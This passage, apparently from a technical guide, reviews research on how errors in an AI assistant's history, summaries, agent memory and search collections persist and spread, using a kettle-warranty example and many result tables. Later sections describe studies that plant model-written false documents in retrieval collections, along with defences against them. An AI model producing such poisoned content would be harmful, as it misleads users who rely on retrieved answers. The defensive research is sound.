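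To check whether long histories alone caused the problem, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length and generated the flagged answers again. Claude found no pollution in the new answers. This is evidence that the content of the history matters more than its length, but the test is lenient, because a second attempt with the original history might also have removed some of the errors, and because the model could not repeat false facts that were no longer in its context.

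Math problems can be scored without relying on a judge's preferences. On 103 word problems revealed one detail at a time, removing the model's earlier answers recovered part of the accuracy lost by spreading the problem over a conversation. With the full history, a model sometimes treated a detail it had invented as part of the problem, or repeated faulty reasoning until it concluded that the problem was impossible.

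### Choosing which answers to drop

Since some messages need the earlier answers and others don't, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide at each turn. It estimates the probability P that the judge will prefer the full-history answer, using the type of message, the length of the history and numerical representations of the text. The software keeps the earlier answers if

P − λ × (l / average l) ≥ τ

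where l is the length of the earlier answers in tokens, λ sets how much that length counts against keeping them, and τ is the threshold. Suppose P is 0.6, the answers are twice the average length, λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.5. The left side is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the software drops them.

With GPT-5.2, the rule kept over 99% of the performance of always using the full history, while using 87% of the tokens. But the classifier predicted the judge's preference poorly, with an F1 score of 0.61. It also learned from judgments of overall quality, so if the judge preferred a clear answer that repeated the false 36-month warranty, the rule would learn to keep that figure.

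Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested removal on split instructions with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replaced every earlier answer with "Acknowledged" and generated the final answer again. Of the 595 tasks that had failed, 303 (51%) then succeeded, but 195 of the 1,329 that had succeeded (15%) then failed. Some answers would have changed on a second attempt anyway, but in a control with Qwen3 14B on 40 conversations, removing the earlier answers improved scores much more than just generating the last answer again. Removal helped all five models call software functions correctly but made four of them worse at writing code.

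The researchers then replaced one answer at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the instruction had lowered the score. On average, 32% of the replacements in a conversation helped, 58% changed nothing and 11% hurt. The result hardly depended on how recent the answer was, so a rule such as "drop the oldest answers" would miss many of the harmful ones.

### Rebuilding the request

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes a method called AC3 that uses a second model as an analyser. It works in three steps:

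1. The analyser reads only the user's messages and writes out the full request.
2. It compares the assistant's earlier answers with that request and lists what they got right and wrong.
3. The software either adds this analysis to the conversation or replaces the conversation with the request, the work that passed the comparison, and the user's latest message.

The first step excludes the assistant's answers because they can mislead the analyser too. The table shows accuracy on split instructions that GPT-5-mini had often failed. Each figure comes from one run on 19 to 25 questions.

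| Context | Mathematics | Code | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 60% | 16% | 4% |
| Answers dropped | 85% | 74% | 32% |
| Full history plus analysis, request written from user's messages only | 80% | 53% | 32% |
| Full history plus analysis, request written from all messages | 40% | 11% | 8% |

Telling the analyser to ignore the answers did not close the gap. This is a reason to be careful with a suggestion from Laban and Hayashi. They recommend asking a model that has gone wrong to consolidate everything the user has told it, then taking the result to a new conversation. The model would write that text with its own wrong answers still in context, so it is safer to start the new conversation with only the user's messages.

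AC3's benefit came from rebuilding the request rather than from picking out false sentences precisely. When the researchers planted one false and one true statement in each of 126 conversations, replacing the conversation removed the false statement in 123 of them, but usually removed the true one too.

On real conversations, a GPT-5-mini judge preferred AC3's answers to those written with the full history and to those written with the model's earlier answers removed. In one check, however, three other judges preferred the answers written with the earlier ones removed.

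Removal failed when the agent needed its earlier work. In a simulated telephone company's support service, agents solved 68% to 79% of cases with the full history and none without their earlier messages, because those messages held the results of every diagnostic test. The most cautious version of AC3 solved 58% to 72%. An assistant that looks up orders for a shop has the same problem. The shop could store lookup results separately from the assistant's wording, so that the software can drop the wording and keep the results, though the study did not test this.

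### A shorter history can still be false

Agents on long tasks often have to shorten their history, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the usual method, compaction, in which the agent summarises its history or keeps only part of it. Whatever it leaves out no longer reaches the model. *Slipstream* (2026) points out that the summary may also add something the original did not support, and that the agent's later behaviour is not an independent check for such errors, because every later step depends on the summary.

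*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much summarizing an agent's history hurts its performance, using 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three of its earlier attempts. Partway through each task, twelve recent models each compressed the history to about a tenth of its length, and the original agent then continued from the summary. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries from the best model, Claude Opus 5. Some failures may be due to the step limit, which allowed no more steps than one earlier successful run had used.

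The agent repeated work when summaries left out its progress, and stopped too early when they presented tentative evidence as settled. Late summaries did more harm than early ones in web research, where the evidence existed only in the history, but less harm in programming, because the finished work was already saved in the files.

These results look worse than those of Huang and colleagues, whose one-sentence summaries worked well. But they kept the user's messages in full, and the model could respond to many of those messages without seeing its earlier answers.

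A faithful summary can also preserve an error. For example, a customer writes that she bought a K200 kettle in March 2025 and asks about the warranty. Without checking the policy, the assistant answers that the warranty should last 36 months, which would cover her until March 2028. She adds that the kettle leaks and that she is home only on Fridays. The software then summarizes the conversation as "K200 bought March 2025, leaking. Under warranty until March 2028. Collect on a Friday."

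When she asks whether the repair can wait until June 2027, the model reads the summary and tells her it can, but her warranty ends in March 2027. Comparing the summary with the conversation wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the wrong date is in both. The summary also makes the error harder to notice because it leaves out the word "should" and the 36-month figure, which a checker could have compared directly with the policy.

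The AC3 experiments found the same weakness. On 107 database tasks, GPT-5.4 mini scored 56% with the full history and 76% when AC3 rebuilt the request. It scored 53% in one run and 48% in another when given summaries from a model instructed to preserve the content faithfully. The summarising model did not point out an error by the assistant in any of 340 summaries.

The shop should therefore check claims against its records before summarising them, and keep the source next to each one: "Bought March 2025 (order record). Warranty 24 months (policy)." It should also save the original conversation outside the model's context so staff can return to it. These steps matter even more if the summary goes into the agent's memory, where it can affect other customers.

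### When to restart

Several signs suggest that a conversation needs a fresh start:

- The customer corrects the assistant, but the next answer still uses the old information.
- An answer contains details from an earlier, different request.
- A lookup contradicts a claim that later answers have relied on.
- An agent keeps repeating a search or action that has already failed.
- The assistant answered before it had the necessary details and has been patching that answer ever since.

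These signs match failures in the studies above, but none tested them as a set of triggers. An automatic trigger may be hard to build. On the split instructions, AC3's analyser flagged a problem in 94% to 99% of the turns it examined, so it almost always intervened.

The software should copy the customer's own messages into the new context, look up the relevant facts again and add any tool results that the task still needs. If the customer refers to "the second option", the software should check that option and then copy it too. The customer's messages also need checking. If she has written "since I have a 36-month warranty", the false figure will remain even if the software drops every answer from the assistant.

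## Deciding what an agent stores in memory

Once a false warranty date is in an agent's memory, it can affect every later customer with the same kettle. An agent with a memory works in a cycle:

1. Retrieve records of similar past tasks.
2. Act, using those records as examples.
3. Judge whether the task went well.
4. Store a record of the task, or discard it.
5. Delete old records from time to time.

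Suppose one record shows the support agent approving a free repair based on the false claim that "the K200 has a 36-month warranty". A customer with a 30-month-old K200 asks for a repair. The agent retrieves the record, approves the repair and stores the new case, so the next search finds two records with the same error. Each further wrong record can do more harm than the last, as Bodner found with retrieved examples.

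In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this cycle in three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One agent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and one identifies attacks from network traffic. Each started with 100 or 180 records in memory and attempted between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks.

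The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. To measure the harm from stored errors, the researchers repeated the driving tasks with the same retrieved records but replaced the agent's own paths in them with correct ones. The agent immediately did better than the ordinary version. Its lead grew over time when the memory accepted every task or relied on a judge model, and disappeared when the memory accepted only good paths.

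### Four rules for storing

Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding records to memory. Under the "correct answer" rule, software compares each result with the known answer, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer.

| What the agent adds to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Every task | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
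| Tasks that a model approves | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Tasks that match the correct answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Storing everything was the worst rule for all three agents, and checking against the correct answer was the best. Storing only what the model approved gave mixed results, and on driving it led to a score 3.5 points lower than adding nothing to memory.

The driving judge used an easier standard than the test. Under its prompt, a path was acceptable if it led roughly towards the goal, stayed on drivable ground and avoided collisions. The test required the path to stay close to the correct one, so the judge could approve a path that failed the test. The starting records contained correct paths, and the agent read only one record per task, so it could read a flawed new record instead of a correct one.

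The large gain on hospital records is weak evidence that the filter keeps false answers out of memory, because the "judge" there was the agent's own signal that it had finished. The agent added about 1,780 records but answered only about 750 tasks correctly, so more than half of the new records must have been wrong. The signal probably helped by excluding runs that never reached an answer. It would not exclude the false kettle answer, because the agent finished that case normally.

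*Remember Me, Refine Me* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested a memory system called ReMe, which stores short lessons instead of whole tasks. The table shows how Qwen3 8B did on a test of calling software functions.

| Memory | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3% |
| Starting lessons only | 44.5% |
| Plus lessons from every new task | 40.8% |
| Plus lessons from successful new tasks only | 44.3% |
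| Full method | 45.2% |

Adding lessons from every task removed nearly all the benefit of the starting set, and even the full method improved on the starting set by less than a point. The full method helped much more on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, where it raised the success rate from 17.1% with the starting lessons to 24.7%.

### Deleting unused and unhelpful records

Xiong and colleagues also tested two deletion rules. The first removes a record that the agent has rarely retrieved in the last 200 or 300 tasks. The second waits until the agent has retrieved a record about five times, then removes it if the tasks that used it went badly on average. The table gives separate results for agents that judged success against the correct answer and agents that relied on a model's judgment.

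| Success judged by | Records deleted | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | None | 38.89% | 50.94% | 63.33% |
| Correct answer | Rarely used | 39.04% | 50.94% | 61.83% |
| Correct answer | Poor results | 42.65% | 51.81% | 67.67% |
| Correct answer | Both kinds | 42.88% | 49.81% | 63.50% |
| Model | None | 31.35% | 37.04% | 60.67% |
| Model | Rarely used | 30.30% | 36.39% | 59.58% |
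| Model | Poor results | 32.04% | 34.02% | 53.08% |
| Model | Both kinds | 29.52% | 35.63% | 53.83% |

Deleting rarely used records mainly saves space. When the software checked results against correct answers, this cut the hospital agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 with almost no loss of accuracy. Deleting records with poor results improved all three agents when the software had the correct answers. When a model judged the results instead, the same rule lowered the network agent's accuracy by 7.6 points, because inaccurate judgments can remove good records as well as add bad ones.

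This rule can keep a false record even if the judge makes no mistakes, because the score depends on which tasks used the record. Suppose ten customers ask for K200 repairs. Eight bought their kettles within the last 24 months, and two bought theirs 30 months ago. The false 36-month record leads to the right decision for the first eight, so it scores 0.8. That is above the 0.7 threshold that Xiong and colleagues used for hospital records and the 0.5 threshold that ReMe uses, so the record would stay in memory. The shop should therefore withdraw any record as soon as it contradicts the policy, whatever its score.

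### Rules that return after deletion

Many agents also store general rules that a model has inferred from past tasks. After several approved repairs, for example, a model might write "Approve K200 repairs for 36 months after purchase." If an employee deletes this rule, the records of repairs approved because of it are still there. The model can infer the same rule from those records the next time it looks for patterns in past cases.

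Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. Their alternative keeps the record of each task and its outcome but never stores a rule. When a new task arrives, the software retrieves similar records and chooses one of four options:

- show the agent the records as they are
- have a model extract useful actions from the successes
- have it write a general plan from the successes
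- have it write warnings from the failures

The choice depends mostly on how well each option worked on up to ten similar tasks, with a small deduction for the extra model call. The software discards any plan or warning after the task.

The researchers tested this design on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks and then attempted new tasks with its memory frozen.

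| Model and test | Records only | Rules only | Records and rules | Records with temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout, science | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
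| Qwen3-Coder-Next, science | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, household | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, shopping | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, science | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| Average | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

Temporary guidance scored best in seven of the nine combinations. With Gemma, storing both records and rules did better on science, and an older method called Reflexion reached 98.0% on household tasks. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

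A narrower comparison used the same kind of guidance but either discarded it or kept it for later tasks. Discarding it was better in all four combinations tested, by 28.0 and 12.3 points for Llama and by 3.3 and 6.7 points for Qwen. Screening new rules with GPT-5.5 did not solve the problem. For the shopping agent, screening raised the rules-only memory's score from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding the approved rules to the temporary-guidance design lowered that design's score from 56.0% to 44.0%.

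Correct rules can still help. On 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen succeeded on 23% without rules, 40% with correct rules written for the test, and 20% with incorrect rules, which is about one task fewer than without rules.

The evidence that errors return in this way is weaker than the evidence for discarding rules. Wang and colleagues marked a rule as suspect if agents did at least five points worse on tasks where they retrieved it. In most of the six settings they examined, rules that came from runs with a suspect rule in context were more often suspect. But this may only be because agents retrieved those rules on harder tasks.

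Discarding rules doesn't remove the false cases either. If the memory still contains ten K200 repairs wrongly marked as successes, a model can infer the 36-month warranty again for each new customer. The shop has to correct those records as well.

### Repeated rewriting

Some systems have a model revise its stored lessons after every task or batch of tasks. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles it could solve without memory. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one.

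Newer models show a similar decline when they manage their own memories. The table gives their accuracy on a stream of such puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Highest with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Memory still helped Claude Sonnet 5 at the end, but every model had fallen at least ten points from its peak. Zhang and colleagues traced the harm to lessons that combined unlike tasks, left out the conditions under which they applied, or fitted a few examples too closely. They recommend keeping the original records and rewriting lessons only when there is a good reason. In the shop's case, a rewrite could shorten "24 months for home use, 12 for business use" to "24 months", and without the original record nobody could recover what was cut.

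### Linking a lesson to its evidence

Original records are too long for an agent to reread in full for every decision. WikiTrace, a system from Lee, Choi and colleagues' *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), stores both the records and short lessons drawn from them. Each lesson links to a summary of the run it came from and to the complete run. The agent starts with all the lessons and is instructed to open the evidence when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, and again whenever an action fails.

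One faulty lesson in their study, generated by an earlier method called ExpeL, was about a household task in which the agent has to look at an object under a lamp. The lesson was that the task ends once the object is beside the lit lamp, but in the original run the task ended only when the agent picked the object up. An agent that followed the lesson failed a task it could solve without any memory.

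An average score can hide such failures, so Lee and colleagues counted gains and losses separately. They first ran an agent without memory three times on each task. Across eight test sets, the agent usually failed 172 tasks and usually solved 649. They then counted how many of the 172 the agent solved with each memory system, and how many of the 649 it failed.

| Memory | Gained, of 172 | Lost, of 649 |
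|---|---|---|
| AWM (stores workflows) | 61 | 53 |
| ReasoningBank (stores strategies) | 66 | 53 |
| ExpeL (stores rules) | 62 | 64 |
| WikiTrace's lessons without the evidence | 98 | 39 |
| WikiTrace | 113 | 26 |

Some of these changes are due to chance. When the agent ran again without memory, it failed an average of 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. The rate was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with WikiTrace. Anyone measuring the harm from a memory needs such a repeat run to avoid blaming the memory for ordinary variation.

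The links explain only part of the improvement. WikiTrace also did better than the unlinked lessons in runs where the agent never opened the evidence, perhaps because its instructions made the agent more selective. WikiTrace cost 17% more per task than the lessons alone. It also puts every lesson in the prompt, which would not work for a very large memory.

A judge model looked for the causes of 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. It attributed 52% of them to a stored item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 20% of the failures. In the other failures attributed to a stored item, the agent applied a sound item to the wrong kind of task, misread it or overlooked a better one. Checking whether items are true before storing them would therefore prevent only some of the harm.

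On two of the benchmarks, lessons from failed runs helped more than lessons from successful runs, and using both kinds helped most. Without links, lessons from failures alone also caused the most losses, at just over 9% of the tasks the agent usually solved. Cao and colleagues found that a single failed attempt often gives too little information to identify its cause. ReMe therefore stores a lesson from a failure only if the agent retries the task with that lesson and succeeds within three attempts. In one comparison, the full system corrected 17 failures and introduced two new ones.

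### Choosing an outcome to check

Most of these experiments provide correct answers, or at least a reliable signal of success, but a working agent often has neither. *MemGuard* (2026) uses only what the agent can observe, such as test results, error messages and confirmations on a web page. A judge model uses this evidence to label each run as a verified success, a verified failure or uncertain, and checks the run again if the judge's uncertainty is high.

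A stronger check compares two actions from the same starting point. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) stores a correction only if the changed action produces a measurably better outcome than the original. The shop could run this comparison in a test copy of its database for software tasks such as finding an order.

What happens after an answer about a warranty may not show whether the answer was correct. The customer thanks the assistant, the software closes the case and the repair goes ahead even if the kettle was not covered. A customer who receives a free repair by mistake has little reason to complain. The shop should therefore ignore these signs of success and compare the warranty period in the answer with the policy.

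Some systems look for agreement instead. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) admits facts that pass a self-consistency test, which can miss an error that the model repeats every time. It measures success by the share of false facts in the memory, which the experiments can calculate from labels but a working system would need audits or human reviewers to estimate. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) stores a lesson only if two reviewing models approve it, and warns that even unanimous approval doesn't guarantee that the lesson is correct. Its reviewers read previously stored lessons in the same part of the prompt as the policy, so an old error could influence the review. A judge model's bias towards its own writing adds to the risk.

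Checking a memory against the conversation it came from doesn't catch errors in the conversation itself. Checking a summary against its source has the same limitation. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) also points out that each extra detail to verify gives the checker another chance to reject a true memory.

If the shop can't tell whether a claim is true, it can keep the case for its staff but exclude it from the records that agents retrieve. It can check a random sample of these cases by hand to find out how often they contain errors.

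A record of a genuine success can also become misleading later. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents records of successful household tasks from an older version of the software, which used slightly different commands. With Qwen2.5 14B, the success rate fell from 72.4% without retrieved records to 20.1% with them. Updating 19 of the 877 lines that contained commands raised it to 82.1%. With records that used the current commands from the start, it was 79.9%. A record should therefore include the version of the software and policy it relied on, even if its outcome was correct.

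### Tracing what a false record produced

Models write much of what a memory contains. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports an experiment with long conversations in which a model produced 967 memories from 2,795 messages. Deleting a false message does not delete the memories that repeat it. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests for this problem by deleting an original record and checking whether a model can recover the information from a summary made before the deletion. Version 2.2.1 of mem0, a memory system for agents, keeps even the text of a deleted memory by copying it into its history table.

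*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes tracking which messages were in the context when the model wrote each new one, so that software can remove everything that followed from a deleted message. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, add a way to rebuild what is still useful:

1. Follow the links from the false record to every summary, rule or saved result that used it, and then to everything that used those.
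2. Withdraw all of these items before repairing any of them.
3. Rebuild the items that still have enough valid evidence.
4. Test each new version, and return it to use only if it passes and everything it depends on has passed too.

If the software repaired items one at a time and left the rest available, an agent could retrieve the old kettle rule while the software was still correcting the summary the rule was based on.

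Zhao and colleagues tested six existing memory systems after deletions, corrections and changes to tools, and found that between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained available to the agent. Their own method left none, but this follows from its design and assumes that the system has recorded every link. After corrections, it restored 45% of the items it tried to repair in one benchmark and 33% in the other. After deletions, it restored 22% and 5%. Withdrawing every affected item also left no false ones in use, and a shop that can look up its policies again may not need anything more complicated.

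A link shows only that a record was in the context, so following links will also find items that the record didn't influence. It is safer to withdraw the linked items temporarily and check them than to assume they are sound. Tracing is impossible if the links are missing. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, notes that merging records into summaries can destroy the information needed to trace them. Tracing also can't undo a decision that another agent has already acted on.

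### An order of work for the shop

The shop could store each repair case in the following form:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | Repair of a K200 bought in March 2025 |
| Evidence | Order record; warranty policy, version 3 (24 months) |
| Action | Repair approved in November 2026 |
| Outcome | Correct: software compared the dates with the policy |
| Memory used | Cases 212 and 340 |
| Later items that used this case | Lesson 17 |

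1. **Store the case before any lesson.** The record should include what the agent looked up and did. Like a demonstration, a lesson should describe a method and leave the warranty period itself in the policy.

2. **Choose the outcome in advance.** For each type of task, the shop should decide which evidence counts as success. A date comparison can settle whether a repair was covered, while a polite reply from the customer can't. Cases without such evidence stay out of the agent's searches.

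3. **Save the links as the agent works.** The software should record which cases and lessons the agent read, because nobody can reliably reconstruct this list later. It should also save the versions of the policy and tools.

4. **Delete for separate reasons.** Software can archive unused cases on a schedule. Poor results should prompt a review, and should lead to automatic deletion only if the shop trusts its measure of success. A contradiction with the policy or a change of policy should take the affected cases out of use at once.

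5. **Withdraw first, then repair.** When staff find a false case, the software should hide it and everything linked to it, then recheck those items against the policy. Some systems keep a hidden copy for audits, as the survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes. This suits an ordinary error, but not a customer's request to erase personal data.

6. **Compare the agent with and without its memory.** The shop should run the same set of test cases several times each way and count gains and losses separately. As in the test of demonstrations, the set should include a 30-month-old K200.

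## Searching collections that contain AI-written text

An agent's memory usually holds only its own records, but a search collection can mix text from many writers. The shop's collection might contain the warranty policy, manufacturers' pages, old support tickets and help articles that a model drafted.

Model-written text in a searched collection can do harm in three ways. It can be false. It can crowd out other text, so that searches return many versions of the same thing, true or not. And a model may rely on its own writing more than on equally good text from elsewhere. Studies often measure only one of these harms, and a defence against one may not reduce the others.

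### How a saved answer becomes a search result

Before anyone can search a document, software splits it into short passages and adds them to an index. Keyword search scores each passage by the words it shares with the question, giving more weight to rare words such as "K200". It often uses a formula called BM25. Embedding search uses a model to turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, then finds the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Some systems also rerank the top results, for example by having a language model compare them with the question. The best five or ten passages go into the prompt.

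These steps select text by relevance, and a saved answer is highly relevant because a model wrote it in reply to a similar question. The policy may contain only "Small kitchen appliances: 24 months", while the ticket contains "The K200 kettle has a 36-month warranty".

In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) measured this advantage on 200 questions from each of four datasets. Five models each wrote one passage to answer each question, and the researchers added these passages to a collection of human-written text. With keyword search, AI-written passages took 20% to 58% of the top five places, depending on the dataset. With three kinds of embedding search, they took 65% to 86%.

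Those passages answered the exact test questions, so AI-written text on the open web may rank lower than they did. Such text is still common there. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, collected the pages that ChatGPT cited for about 1,000 questions and checked them with GPTZero, a detector of AI-written text. It classified 39% of the pages as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026 and 43% in June.

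### False passages among true ones

In an early test, described in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, Pan, Pan and colleagues (2023) added one document written by GPT-3.5 for each question to two large collections. They used Wikipedia for 1,500 general questions and a news collection for 1,534 questions about Covid-19. The added documents made up about 0.1% of the news collection and even less of Wikipedia.

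In one version, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for background on each question, so any errors were accidental. In the others, they had it promote a false answer. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly by the system that did best on Wikipedia.

| Documents added | Wikipedia | Covid-19 news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 23.6% |
| Background, with accidental errors | 47.4% | 20.1% |
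| Articles supporting a false answer | 42.3% | 15.7% |
| Real passages edited to support a false answer | 42.8% | 19.3% |
| Restatements of a false answer | 30.5% | 11.7% |

Across four systems, the deliberate falsehoods lowered scores by 14% to 87% of their original level, and the accidental errors, which are closer to the shop's problem, lowered them by up to 39%. The damage was usually greater on the news questions, and Pan and colleagues suggest this was because the news collection did not have as much good evidence for each question. A shop with one line of policy and dozens of tickets about the same kettle also has little good evidence to retrieve.

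They also tested two defences on GPT-3.5, which scored 37.1% on the clean Wikipedia collection. One added a warning to the prompt that some passages might be misleading. The other divided the passages into groups, had the model answer from each group, and took the most common answer.

| Documents added | No defence | Warning | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles supporting a false answer | 30.1% | 32.5% | 33.3% |
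| Edited real passages | 27.3% | 25.5% | 30.7% |
| Restatements of a false answer | 23.7% | 23.7% | 29.0% |

Voting recovered between a third and a half of the lost accuracy. The warning helped in only one case and did harm in another. Giving the model more passages to try to dilute the false ones made little difference or made things worse.

A more recent experiment found much less damage. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, took ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions and gradually added 20 AI-written documents. In one version, a model had replaced facts in these documents with plausible errors. The altered documents filled 24% of the top ten places in keyword search when ten had been added, and 19% when all 20 had. Reranking with GPT-5-nano, a small model, kept their share below 0.1%.

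Answer accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6% with keyword search and from 68.4% to 67.9% with reranking. GPT-5-nano also wrote the answers, and at most 0.5% of its citations were to the altered documents.

The paper calls the 19% harmful content, but it is the share of top results that came from the altered set. A judge model rated 38% of that set correct, so probably less than 19% of the top results contained a planted error. The reranker may also work less well for the shop. A model wrote the altered documents without seeing the real pages, so the reranker may have ranked them low because they matched the question poorly, whereas the false kettle ticket is an excellent match.

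False passages can also keep their influence as a system adds its own answers to the collection. Chen and colleagues tested this by starting with passages that supported false answers and running ten rounds of questions. In each round, models used search to answer, and the software saved their answers. The models corrected some errors, but on two of the four datasets the planted false answers outnumbered the correct ones.

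### Less variety at the same accuracy

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues ran the same ten rounds without planting anything false. Human-written text fell to less than 10% of the top 50 results on every dataset. The models' answers stayed about as accurate, but search got worse. On the two datasets for which the paper gives figures, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results fell by about a fifth between the first and last rounds.

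Accuracy held steady because the results had split into two groups. By the tenth round, nearly all of the top five passages contained the right answer when a model answered a question correctly, and almost none did when it answered wrongly. Fewer than 1% of questions switched between right and wrong from one round to the next.

Some errors can therefore become permanent while overall accuracy stays the same, so someone who tracked only overall accuracy would miss them. In the shop, the policy would still be in the collection, but ranked below so many copies of the 36-month answer that the assistant never read it.

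Yu and colleagues found a similar loss of variety with documents that a model had compiled from the original Google results. When the compiled documents made up two-thirds of the pool, they filled about 80% of the top ten places. Accuracy hardly changed with keyword search and rose slightly, from 68% to 70%, with reranking. The judge model had rated 67% of the compiled documents correct, compared with 52% of the originals, so in this experiment AI-written text was better evidence on average than the pages it displaced.

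Both studies measured falsehood by checking answers against a reference, but their most quoted findings, about the disappearance of human-written text, are about variety rather than falsehood.

### A model's preference for its own writing

Druck and Smith, who work for the company Graphite Growth, chose questions with many reasonable answers, such as "What are the best video games of all time today?" They left out questions with one correct answer and did not measure falsehood. In each round, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered a question ten times from a set of web pages. The model then expanded one or more of its answers into articles, which replaced some of the pages or were added to the pool that the software searched.

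A simulation counted as collapsed if all ten answers named the same things or, for questions that did not ask for a list, if every pair of answers compared had essentially the same meaning. Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (80%) collapsed. In the most realistic version, where the new articles had to compete in search, the rate was about 75%. Answers did not converge in a control without the added articles.

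A single article was often enough to start the effect, so repetition alone doesn't explain it. At that stage, GPT-5.2 cited 39% of its own articles, 9% of other AI-written pages and 7% of human-written pages. Its articles also tended to answer the question more directly, so Druck and Smith compared only pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance. Among those pages, GPT-5.2 still cited 38% of its own and 13% of the others.

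It is unclear whether the model preferred its own style or its own conclusions. The study did not test whether one model favours another's articles, or compare a false article with a true one. But if the preference extends to facts, the shop's assistant could give its old ticket more weight than the policy even when both are in its prompt.

### Allow-lists and credibility scores

The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) sorts defences by whether they act during retrieval, reranking or generation, or trace the problem back to its source afterwards. The simplest defence is an allow-list, which limits each retrieval search to approved sources, just as a claim checker should limit its evidence. A search about warranties would cover the policy and the manufacturer's terms but no tickets.

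An allow-list has to specify how a document was written as well as where it is stored. If a model drafts a help article from old tickets and an employee saves it in the approved folder, a list based only on location lets through any false figure in the article. A search limited to approved sources also returns nothing when those sources don't cover the question, so the assistant needs an instruction to say so instead of guessing.

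Credibility weighting keeps every source but lowers the rank of doubtful ones. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies a document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source, such as 0.90 for government pages and 0.30 for AI-written ones. If the shop gave its policy a weight of 0.90, a policy passage with a similarity of 0.6 would score 0.54, and an AI-written ticket with a similarity of 0.9 would score 0.27.

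In their test on 120 health documents, ten of them planted and misleading, the weights reduced the planted documents' share of the top five results only from 32% to 28%, and the share rose for two of the ten questions. The test was so small that this is weak evidence either way. But the software already had all ten planted documents labelled as AI-written or user-submitted, so an allow-list without those categories would have removed every one. Weighting makes more sense where the shop can't do without the doubtful sources.

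Neither method works if the labels are wrong. Some systems therefore have a model judge credibility from the content. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang et al., 2026) tested this on questions that require facts from several documents. Llama 3 8B answered 49.9% of one set of questions correctly with clean documents. Adding one misleading document to the ten or so real ones for each question lowered this to 19.3%. The table shows how well several defences worked with perfect credibility scores and with scores from a model.

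| Defence | Perfect scores | Model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| State each document's credibility in the prompt | 48.4% | 38.5% |
| Remove documents with low scores | – | 38.6% |
| CrAM | 50.8% | 33.4% |
| ReliableRAG | 53.4% | 40.3% |

CrAM reduces the attention that parts of the model pay to doubtful documents. ReliableRAG splits documents into single facts, scores each for credibility and relevance, and links the best ones into a chain that leads to the answer. (The table shows the version that did better with a model's scores.)

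With perfect scores, stating each document's credibility nearly restored the original accuracy. With a model's scores, even the best method recovered only about two-thirds of the lost accuracy, so the quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of method. The model could also use general knowledge to judge these facts, which come from Wikipedia, but it could not judge claims about the K200's warranty that way.

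### Answering from each document separately

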